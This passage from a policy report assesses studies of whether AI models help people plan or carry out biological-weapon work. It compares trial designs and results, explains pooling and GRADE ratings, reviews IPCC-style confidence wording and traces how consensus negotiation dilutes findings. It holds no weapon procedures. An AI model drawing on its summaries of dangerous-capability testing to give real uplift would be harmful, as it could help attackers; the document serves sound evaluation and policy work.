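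The table compares this study with the main ones from earlier sections. It lists the model, safeguards and comparison group, which McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report.

| Study | Participants | Model and date | Safeguards | Comparison group | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, mixed skills | Two unnamed models, summer 2023 | On | 4 teams with internet only | Attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9; not significant |
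| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | GPT-4, 2023 | Off for biologists, on for students | Half of each group, internet only | Written answers | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant after correction |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 people new to the laboratory | o1, 2024 | Probably on | 5 people with internet only | Routine bench task | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt; too small to tell |
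| Anthropic | Contractors, 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Off | 8–10 people with internet only | Plan to acquire a weapon | 63% against 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models, first half of 2025 | On | The same people without AI, or a separate group | Computer-based questions and tasks | About 17% against 5% correct; significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Newest models from three developers, mid-2025 | Classifiers off | 76 people with internet only | Eight weeks of bench work | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence; not significant |
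| Anthropic | 33 PhD-level biologists | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Probably off | Internet only | Written virology task | 64% against 37%; significant |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 people with some biology | Unnamed pre-release model, published 2026 | Before final safeguards | 90 people with internet only | Attack plan | No material uplift in biology |

A committee making such a table should go back to the original reports, because even specialists get the details wrong. Gupta and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's 2024 evaluation had no control group or randomisation, though it had both. They also wrote that Mouton and colleagues had tested GPT-4, but RAND never named the models it tested.

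### Conflicts that disappear

Zhang and colleagues tested novices' answers on a computer, while Hong and colleagues tested whether novices succeeded at lab work. Both studies used AI models from 2025. AI can help greatly with the first and only slightly with the second, so both results can be right.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two trials, even though the bench result was imprecise. The core-sequence result converts to an odds ratio of about 0.8, compared with 4.16 for the computer-based tests. If AI had the same effect in both trials, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100. Hong and colleagues calculated that the bench trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it would probably have detected a fourfold increase. Active Site's statement that its result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect"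 is fair.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The type of task is the most obvious explanation for the gap, but the participants also differed. Some in the computer-based trial had experience evaluating AI models and writing prompts, while those in the laboratory trial had a four-hour course. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in skill at using AI.

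Anthropic's results seem to conflict too. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a 2024 experiment in which the company found no evidence that Claude helped people with basic biology procedures. A year later, contractors with Claude Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as the control group. But Anthropic had changed both the model and the task, from basic procedures to a written plan, so readers cannot tell from these two results which change mattered.

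The age of the models explains another apparent conflict. OpenAI found no significant gain among biologists using GPT-4, while Anthropic found a clear gain among biologists using Mythos Preview, released about three years later. OpenAI's biologists also scored higher with AI, so the two results may not differ in direction.

Some researchers use a different comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used either Beam, its new model, or Kimi K3, a rival model. This comparison is suited to measuring what Beam's release would add to the risk from models like Kimi K3. But if both models doubled a novice's score, the trial would show no difference between them. Reflection nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A trial without an internet-only group cannot support that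 claim, and Reflection also reported that the sample was small, included a significant outlier and gave no statistically significant result.

Even a single study can produce opposite results. Gupta and colleagues found that, for at least one kind of weapon, AI significantly changed the scores of new plans in one direction and those of revised plans in the other. The model and scoring were the same, so the effect of AI may depend on when a person starts using it.

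### Conflicts that remain

The clearest remaining conflict is between Anthropic's Opus 4 trial and Amazon's study. Both teams asked people without advanced training to write a plan, gave the control group internet access, and had specialists score the plans. Anthropic measured a gain of 38 percentage points, almost four times the 10 per cent that Amazon required, so Amazon's strict standard cannot explain the disagreement.

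Chance is also an unlikely explanation, despite Anthropic's small groups. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a 38-point gap between two groups of nine would be about four standard errors. More plausibly, Claude Opus 4 was better at biology than Amazon's model, or the tasks rewarded different things. Anthropic's contractors had up to two days, while Amazon's participants had one day for each plan and worked within a scenario that fixed the weapon, the target and a $7,500 budget. Amazon did not name its model, and Anthropic published too little about its task and marking to show which explanation is right. An independent reviewer could find out fairly cheaply by having one set of specialists mark both sets of plans.

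Readers of the Active Site result also disagree about why AI did not help more in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others thought the 2025 models were not good enough. Repeating the study with current models would help settle this.

The evidence on who gains most is also unsettled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also argues that established experts mostly gain speed and breadth. This is plausible, but none of the studies in the table gave novices, students and experts the same model and the same task.

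### Why counting studies misleads

Five of the eight studies in the table found no clear uplift in biology. If a committee treated this as a five-to-three verdict against uplift, it would be using what statisticians call vote counting, which often gives the wrong answer when studies are small.

Suppose that AI really does help, and that five independent studies each have 30 per cent power. The figure is realistic, since the Active Site trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Each study then has a 70 per cent chance of a null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant. The chance that at least three of the five are null is the sum of the chances of three, four and five:

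10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The majority of studies would therefore be wrong about 84 per cent of the time. More studies of the same size would make this worse. With 25 of them, the chance that most find no significant effect is about 98 per cent.

A minority of positive results can be good evidence for an effect. If AI made no difference and each study had a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, exactly two of the five would be significant only about 2 per cent of the time. If AI helped and each study had 30 per cent power, this would happen about 31 per cent of the time. Two positive studies and three null ones are therefore about 14 times as likely if the effect is real. This assumes that researchers published every study. If they had left several null results unpublished, the two positive ones would be much weaker evidence.

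### When pooling is legitimate

A meta-analysis avoids vote counting by combining the studies' estimates into a weighted average. In the simplest version, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more:

pooled estimate = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where w = 1 / (standard error)²

The hypothetical trial described at the start, with 100 people per group, found an uplift of 10 percentage points, plus or minus 12. If researchers ran that trial five times and got the same result each time, a vote count would put all five against uplift, because each margin of error includes zero. Pooling the five trials would give 10 points, plus or minus about 5, which is clear evidence that AI helped.

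The five trials can be pooled because they all measured the same thing. Pooling is legitimate when studies have similar participants, AI systems, comparison groups and outcomes, or when their differences are small enough for an average to be meaningful.

Pooling the studies in the table would be a mistake. For example, combining the odds ratios from the two 2026 novice trials gives about 3.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 to 5.4. Almost 90 per cent of the weight goes to the computer-based trial because its estimate is more precise. The pooled figure greatly overstates the laboratory result and somewhat understates the gain on the computer-based tests. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, gives about 2.0, with an interval from 0.4 to 10, which is too wide to be useful.

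The planning studies are no easier to combine. Dividing each study's gain by the standard deviation of its scores would put the gains on a common scale, but a gain of half a standard deviation on RAND's plans would not necessarily represent the same increase in danger as an equal gain on OpenAI's written answers.

A committee could more sensibly pool studies that repeat the same design. If another team used the Active Site tasks with newer models, analysts could combine the individual results and estimate how uplift changed between model generations.

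### What practitioners say weakens the trials

Even a well-matched set of trials could share the same faults. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified nine problems through interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025, on subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and work. The interviewers included people who had worked on the RAND and Active Site trials, so the criticism comes largely from within the field.

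The only problem they considered unique to AI was that the model can change during a study. One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of systems. In the Active Site trial, participants got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, but only 11 per cent of participants used it, and it made no significant difference. In both trials, the new models probably had little effect on the main result.

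Controls may also use AI secretly. One interviewee expected cheating to matter more than in drug trials, where the control group usually cannot get the drug. If a share c of the controls use AI and benefit as much as the AI group, then:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c)

Four of the 76 controls in the Active Site trial admitted using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, and even if they had benefited fully, a true uplift of 10 points would have appeared as about 9.5. If 30 per cent of the controls used AI, as might happen in a long trial that let people work at home, the same uplift would appear as 7 points. Interviewees suggested an amnesty after the trial, so that people could admit using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

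Keeping AI away from the control group also becomes less realistic as companies build it into ordinary software. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline improves so gradually that nobody notices the total change. If each generation of AI raised the success rate by 30 per cent, five generations would raise it 3.7 times, but a study comparing one generation with the next would show only a 30 per cent gain. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 carries this risk.

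The third problem is that users get better at using AI over time. An interviewee at an AI company said that a complete beginner with AI would probably show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Another said that a trial measures how well people use AI today, while a government often wants to know what they could do with it a few years after release. The Active Site data give some reason to doubt that practice alone would help much, because people who used AI more were no better at growing cells. But participants chose how much to use it, so those who struggled may have asked for more help.

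The interviews show what worries practitioners but not how much each problem distorts the results. The sample was also narrow. Of the 53 people approached, 16 took part, with 14 of them at American institutions and only one at an AI company. Paskov and colleagues concluded that policy should rest on evidence from several studies with complementary designs. This is good advice if the studies address the same question and don't have the same weakness.

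### Indirectness and the GRADE system

The World Health Organization and many other health bodies use a standard method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to record how well studies answer a particular question. Assessors first specify the people, treatment, comparison and outcome they care about. They then rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

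Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Assessors can lower it by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, under five headings:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how the researchers ran the studies.
- **Inconsistency:** unexplained differences between the studies' results.
- **Indirectness:** the gap between what a study measured and the question the assessor has to answer.
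- **Imprecision:** too few people or events to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias:** signs that researchers left some results unpublished.

GRADE normally rates all the evidence on an outcome together. The Active Site trial provides nearly all the evidence on novices at the bench, so the table applies GRADE to that trial alone, for two different questions. The number of levels removed is a judgement.

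| Reason | Did 2025 AI help these novices complete the core sequence? | Would current AI help a novice who intends harm to make a biological weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | None | None |
| Inconsistency | None | None |
| Indirectness | None | Two levels |
| Imprecision | Two levels | Two levels |
| Publication bias | None | None |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |

The trial has a low risk of bias, because its randomisation and blinding were sound and the researchers counted people who dropped out as failures. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group. The Los Alamos pilot, the only other bench trial in the table, had results compatible with the trial's. Nothing suggests publication bias, although three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees will probably never be published.

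Imprecision is a much bigger problem because only nine people completed the core sequence, which left a very wide confidence interval. Another assessor might remove only one level for this, which would raise the first answer to moderate but leave the second at very low.

Indirectness affects only the second question. The evidence is indirect because the participants had no wish to cause harm, the models are out of date, and the tasks were separate, harmless exercises in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

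Diplomats could easily misread a "very low" rating, which describes the certainty of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The rating would also be uninformative if almost every uplift study received it, so a committee should publish its reasons with the grade. Those reasons also help it decide which study to request next. A larger trial with the same 2025 models would reduce only the imprecision, while a large repeat with current models would also reduce the indirectness. No ethical trial could remove all of the indirectness, since researchers cannot recruit people who intend harm or let anyone make a real weapon.

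## Confidence terms used by the IPCC, applied to uplift

GRADE rates the evidence on a question, but a treaty body also has to write findings and tell readers how far they can rely on each one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has the best-known system for this. Its reports use calibrated language, a fixed set of terms with defined meanings. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which the IPCC kept for its next round of reports.

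### Evidence, agreement and confidence

For each important finding, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement, or how far the research supports the same conclusion, as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

Stronger evidence and greater agreement both raise confidence, but no formula converts them into a confidence level. Two careful teams could rate a finding "medium evidence, high agreement" and still assign it different confidence levels. The levels have no numerical meaning and are unrelated to statistical confidence intervals.

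IPCC authors don't always have to assign a confidence level. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a confidence level or a probability. If only one of those is true, they give a confidence level when they can and otherwise report their ratings of evidence and agreement. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues wanted authors to use "low" and "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern, which would easily include biological weapons, and to explain why they were reporting such a finding.

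IPCC authors must also include a traceable account in the chapter, describing the evidence and reasoning behind each rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that members write down their own assessments before any discussion, much as in the IDEA protocol.

### The likelihood scale

Likelihood is a separate scale, which attaches probabilities to words.

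| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95 per cent is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may use these words for a statistical result, a model's output or a formal survey of experts, but when they give the likelihood of an event, their confidence should be high or very high. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. A committee with no idea whether AI helps state programmes should say so, because "about as likely as not" means a probability of between a third and two-thirds.

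In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues calculated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI improved novices' success at a typical laboratory task, which falls within the IPCC's range for "likely". But that probability depends on one statistical model, one laboratory and a small number of successes. Under the rule about high confidence, an assessor with low confidence in it should not write "AI likely helps novices in the laboratory".

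The scale is also too coarse for the risk of an attack. In Righetti's survey, the median reviewer put the annual risk at 0.1 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if AI greatly helped science graduates. Both figures count as "exceptionally unlikely", so the term would hide a sixfold increase. Mastrandrea and colleagues asked authors to pay special attention to outcomes with low probabilities and severe consequences, and a committee would have to publish the numbers for these.

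A probability range alone can't show whether experts disagree. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* gives the example of a probability "between .1 and .9", which could mean that every expert is equally vague, or that some say 0.1 and others 0.9. Righetti found the second pattern among some of his reviewers, whose ranges did not overlap. A treaty body could print the agreement rating beside the range to show which is the case.

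### The IPBES four-box model

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature, uses a simpler scheme with four terms. Moss and Schneider wrote guidance on uncertainty for the IPCC in 2000, and according to CSIRO's *IPBES four-box model*, a poster from Australia's national science agency, the IPBES figure is a modified version of theirs. IPBES defines the terms roughly as follows:

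- **Well established:** a comprehensive synthesis exists, or several independent studies agree.
- **Established but incomplete:** there is general agreement, but the studies are few or address the question imprecisely.
- **Unresolved:** several independent studies exist and their conclusions disagree.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is limited and there are major gaps in knowledge.

Diplomats could learn these terms quickly, and the last two, "unresolved" and "inconclusive", separate a dispute from a lack of research, which people easily confuse. Whether AI helps people without advanced training to write an attack plan is unresolved, because Anthropic and Amazon got very different results. The effect on state programmes is inconclusive, because there is too little research on it.

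The boxes fit the bench evidence less well. The Active Site trial would probably also count as inconclusive, since it is one study with few successes. But it was a careful trial that makes a very large effect improbable, and readers would not learn this if the trial had the same label as the evidence on state programmes. The IPCC's scheme can express the difference but is harder to use.

### How readers understand the words

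Readers don't interpret the likelihood words as the IPCC defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with it.

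One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range next to each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
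| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The table of definitions helped only a little. Of the people who could consult it, 6 per cent gave a range for "very likely" that fitted the IPCC's definition, compared with 3 per cent of those who could not.

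Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 per cent. This is a modest gain, given that the sentence told the volunteers the range. Assignment was also not fully random, because the researchers put the first 79 people only in the two groups without numbers, though this is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

The pattern also held in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a larger experiment with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the words as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to Budescu's university, Fordham, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme words. It also made the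 words' meanings more similar across languages, which may be the most useful result for a treaty body that publishes in the UN's six official languages.

Even with the numbers, only about 40 per cent of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some may have let their own views of climate change influence their answers, although the researchers had asked them not to. Delegates with views about AI companies or rival governments might do the same. The report's subject may also matter, since there is evidence that people read a likelihood word differently when the possible consequences are severe.

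Budescu recommended printing a range every time a likelihood word appears and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows. He also wanted the IPCC to remove the overlaps between its ranges and move their boundaries to match ordinary usage, so that "likely", for example, would mean 60 to 85 per cent. When he and his colleagues tested boundaries based on Americans' everyday use of the words, about 40 per cent of British and Australian interpretations fell within them, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. Changing definitions would make it harder for the IPCC to compare new reports with old ones, but a BWC body would have no old reports and could adopt better boundaries from the start.

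These experiments tested members of the public, and delegates with scientific advisers might do better. They also covered only the likelihood words. "High confidence" has no numerical definition, so researchers can't test readers' understanding of it in the same way, and nothing suggests that readers understand it better than the likelihood words.

Budescu and colleagues also recommended defining the event itself precisely. People may disagree about a statement on a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents because they define "large" differently, whatever they think of the probability. Readers of "AI provides significant uplift" can likewise differ about which AI system is meant, who is using it and what "significant" means.

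### Problems in IPCC practice

IPCC authors have applied the scales inconsistently. The working group on physical climate science uses the likelihood terms much more than the groups on impacts and on reducing emissions, which rely more on confidence. This is partly reasonable, because physical scientists have more models that produce probabilities. But co-authors of the same chapter have also disagreed about when to use which scale, and some teams added the terms at the very end, when time was short. One chapter of the 2019 report on land includes the phrase "will likely be necessary" about changes in land use, apparently using "likely" in its everyday sense. A Reporting Committee that meets six days a year would be at least as prone to such slips.

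Many authors also disagree about how confidence relates to likelihood. Some treat "very high confidence" and "very likely" as nearly the same, using the first for qualitative evidence and the second for numbers. Others use likelihood for the result of an analysis and confidence for their trust in that analysis. The guidance for the 2007 report encouraged the first reading by defining high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. By that definition, the 85.5 per cent from the Active Site trial could have been reported as "high confidence" that AI helps novices in the laboratory. The second reading is safer for uplift research, where the main doubts are about whether a trial resembles the real world.

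Low-confidence findings also tend to be dropped when a report is summarised. They are fairly common in the chapters of the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019, but nearly absent from the summaries for policymakers, which governments have to approve. Authors explained that space is limited and that governments may ask why they are being told something uncertain. A BWC report that also left out low-confidence findings would probably keep its findings on students answering questions and drop those on state programmes.

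Authors can also raise their confidence by making less specific claims. IPCC teams often merge two specific findings into a broader one with a single confidence term, and the broader claim is usually easier to defend. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", but a confidence scale cannot prevent this, because it measures how sure the authors are, not how specific the finding is.

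### The wording of the International AI Safety Report 2026

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, but its findings on biological weapons carry no IPCC-style confidence ratings. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers had full discretion over the text.

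The writers reported that AI systems can provide information relevant to biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that AI "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, they found substantial uncertainty about how much this increases real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. They reported that several companies had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices.

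All four statements are defensible, but some have much stronger support than others. Years of benchmark results would justify very high confidence in the first. The second covers barriers of both knowledge and manual skill, but the evidence is much better for knowledge. The statement about companies describes their decisions, and "could not rule out" is compatible with almost any probability of uplift.

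Some related findings are much more precise. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's summary of the assessment, only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Researchers can count tools, but not the would-be attackers a chatbot has helped. A reader who sees a percentage in one sentence and "can" in the next could easily assume that the percentage is the more important finding.

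Plain prose avoids the misreadings that Budescu and colleagues measured, and it suits a report that covers many risks for a general audience. Its main drawback is that readers can't tell whether the writers have become more certain from one edition to the next. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a "fundamental shift" over the year between the two editions. If both editions had given a confidence level for the same finding, readers could have checked how much the writers' judgement had changed.

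Grades also need to be specific. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November report on frontier AI risks, assesses evidence and severity separately for each category of risk. A BWC body should do the same, because the evidence for a very severe risk can be weak. But the report's entry on misuse cites strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, which is not evidence about biological weapons.

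### Five specimen findings

The table shows how a committee might use the IPCC's terms to grade findings on uplift, based on research published by early November 2026. The ratings are judgements, and another committee could defend slightly different ones.

| Actor and task | Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices on computer tasks | AI models from the first half of 2025 made novices more accurate on biology questions than the internet alone did. | Medium | High | High |
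| Novices at the bench | On average, mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' success rates on routine laboratory tasks by more than about three. | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Novices at the bench | The same models gave novices a modest improvement on those tasks. | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Trained users | Some models released since November 2025 help PhD-level biologists write better laboratory plans than the internet alone does. | Limited | High | Medium |
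| State programmes | AI reduces the number of specialists that a state programme needs. | Limited | Low | Not assigned |

The finding that AI helped with computer tasks rests mainly on the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and the models' own benchmark scores support it. Confidence falls short of "very high" because so few people produced most of the results and one organisation wrote most of the questions. A claim about how much AI helped would deserve medium confidence at best.

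The Active Site trial supports the first bench finding better than the second. Its credible interval for a typical task ended below three but included values at which AI made performance worse, so the evidence that AI helped at all is weaker. Agreement is medium for both findings because the Los Alamos pilot is compatible with the trial but too small to show much agreement.

Neither bench finding applies to current models. If the committee added a finding about current models, such as "2026 models help novices at the bench more than 2025 models did", it would have to describe the finding only as "limited evidence, low agreement". Rodriguez and colleagues thought newer models could produce more uplift, but half of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a 2026 repeat to produce a success rate with AI barely above the 2025 rate.

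For trained users, the trials of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's earlier trial with GPT-4 point in the same direction, so agreement is high. The evidence is limited because Anthropic tested its own models and published few details. If an independent reviewer checked the tasks and individual scores, the evidence rating could rise to medium without a new trial. The finding covers only written plans, because the committee would have no laboratory trial with trained biologists to grade.

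The state programme finding has no confidence level because nobody has measured the effect. In such cases, Mastrandrea and colleagues advised rating the evidence and the level of agreement, and explaining the factors that determine the outcome. Sandbrink and Montague also disagree, with Sandbrink expecting more from AI.

The committee could still make a firmer finding about past state programmes. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended grading a cause separately from an effect that depends on it. The histories by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel would support a finding, perhaps with medium confidence, that organisation and hands-on skill limited those programmes more than access to published knowledge did. The claim that AI would loosen those limits is separate, and has limited evidence and low agreement. If the committee merged the two claims, readers could take the medium confidence in the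 history to apply to the prediction.

### One sentence for all of them

Combining these findings into one brief statement would misrepresent them. "AI gives significant uplift to people trying to make biological weapons (high confidence)" would be wrong, because the high confidence applies only to novices answering questions. "AI does not give significant uplift" would contradict the results on computer tasks and on written plans. An averaged grade of "medium confidence" would be too low for the finding on novices and would imply knowledge of state programmes that nobody has.

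The remaining option is a sentence such as "AI may assist some actors with some relevant tasks (very high confidence)". This was already true of GPT-4 in 2024 and will be true of every future model. A government could not use it to decide whether to tighten laboratory security, screen orders of synthetic DNA or watch a rival's research institutes.

Simple probability explains why combined sentences tend to go wrong in one of these two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AI giving real help is 95 per cent for novices on computer tasks, 80 per cent for trained users, 70 per cent for novices at the bench and 50 per cent for state programmes. If the four are independent, the chance that AI helps all of them is:

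0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 0.27

The chance that it helps at least one is:

1 − (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.998

In the IPCC's terms, it is "unlikely" that AI helps all four kinds of user and "virtually certain" that it helps at least one. Those terms assume the four results are independent, but a model that helps one kind of user probably helps others. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the two probabilities would be 50 and 95 per cent, or "about as likely as not" and "very likely". Even with this narrower gap, two delegations could cite the same evidence for opposite conclusions, depending on whether they meant all kinds of user or only some.

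The five findings in the table total fewer than 100 words, so brevity is a poor reason to merge them. A committee that had to shorten the list would do better to omit a finding and record the omission.

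## Negotiated consensus and the dilution of findings

A committee could write precise findings on uplift and still lose that precision when it adopts its report. If every participant must accept the text, anyone who dislikes a finding can press the others to weaken it until nobody objects. Critics call the result of this dilution a lowest-common-denominator conclusion.

Political negotiations often end in softened agreements. In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, countries agreed only to continue discussions until 2028, although many had wanted a commitment to binding rules. The talks run by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Bargaining is how governments decide what to do, but it is a poor way to answer a question of fact, such as whether AI helped novices in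 a laboratory trial.

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC has been asking governments to agree on scientific findings for more than 30 years. Its authors write long chapters, which governments accept as a whole, and a much shorter summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

Governments first comment on the draft summary in writing, and the authors revise it. Delegates and authors then meet for about a week. The chair shows each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the chapters support them. Small groups reword the hardest passages and bring them back to the session. A sentence passes once no government objects. The method would be familiar to BWC delegates, who have handled their own draft in much the same way.

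The authors' one firm power is to refuse a sentence in the summary that the chapters do not support, because the summary must be consistent with the chapters. They cannot make governments keep a sentence. A government that dislikes an accurate finding will probably fail to reverse it, but may get it shortened, blurred or removed. Under the IPCC's rules, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the differing views are explained and, on request, recorded. In practice, delegates usually reword or cut the disputed text instead.

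Negotiators can change confidence terms too. In Brussels in April 2007, the draft summary on the effects of climate change gave very high confidence to the finding that warming was already affecting many natural systems. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia objected, and authors who thought the evidence justified the term protested. Governments approved a headline finding with no confidence term.

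### The figures removed in 2014

The best-documented case of dilution is the IPCC's 2014 summary on reducing emissions, which governments approved in Berlin. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fast in upper-middle-income countries, including China. Governments were due to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and several feared that others would use the groups to argue about who should cut emissions. Delegates removed the figures from the summary, though the full report kept them.

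Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, who had worked on the report, described the episode that July in "Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries", published in *Science*. They thought the deletions removed information that policymakers needed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates had cut almost 75 per cent of the summary's text on that subject because they could not agree on a longer version.

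*Political Implications of Data Presentation*, published in the same issue by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the report, was less critical of the governments. It argued that any way of grouping countries has political consequences, so the choice is never purely scientific. This is a fair point, because the same data grouped by region or by emissions per person would have drawn attention to different countries. But it is a better reason to add a second figure than to remove the first.

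In a BWC report on uplift, a table listing AI models by their developer's country would probably meet the same objections as the income groups. A finding about openly available models might too, if most of the strongest ones came from one country. Sorting the evidence by type of actor is safer, because "novice" and "state programme" do not identify any government. A government that other states suspect of having a weapons programme might still want the "state programme" category removed.

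### Understatement by scientists

Scientists can weaken a finding before any diplomat sees it. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's search for agreement had led it to neglect the extremes of what might happen. Their main example was sea level rise, which the IPCC projected in 2001 at 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100 and in 2007 at 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The upper figure fell partly because the 2007 range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the scientists could not model well enough to agree on. They stated the omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have thought that the worst case had improved.

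The problem with the 2007 range was different from what happened in Berlin. Negotiating governments tend to make a text vaguer or shorter, but the 2007 range was too precise because it covered only the part of the problem that the scientists could calculate. An uplift committee would make the same mistake if it published a range for novices as its overall range for AI uplift and mentioned trained groups only in a note.

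Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) offered a broader explanation in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* They argued that scientists value restraint and scepticism so highly that they tend to choose the less alarming of two defensible estimates. One of their cases was sea level. Rahmstorf and colleagues had found in 2007 that it rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the IPCC's central projection had been under 2.

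The argument is plausible but rests on only a few cases. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. One chapter of its 2007 report said the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, which was far too early. Governments check the summary line by line but not the chapters, and the mistake was not in the summary.

It is even less clear that "least drama" would apply to biological weapons. American intelligence agencies overstated Iraq's programmes before 2003, and the experts who forecast the Active Site trial expected far more help from AI than it found. People who study threats for a living may tend to overstate them. A BWC body should therefore not correct for scientific caution.

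### Evidence that approval does less harm

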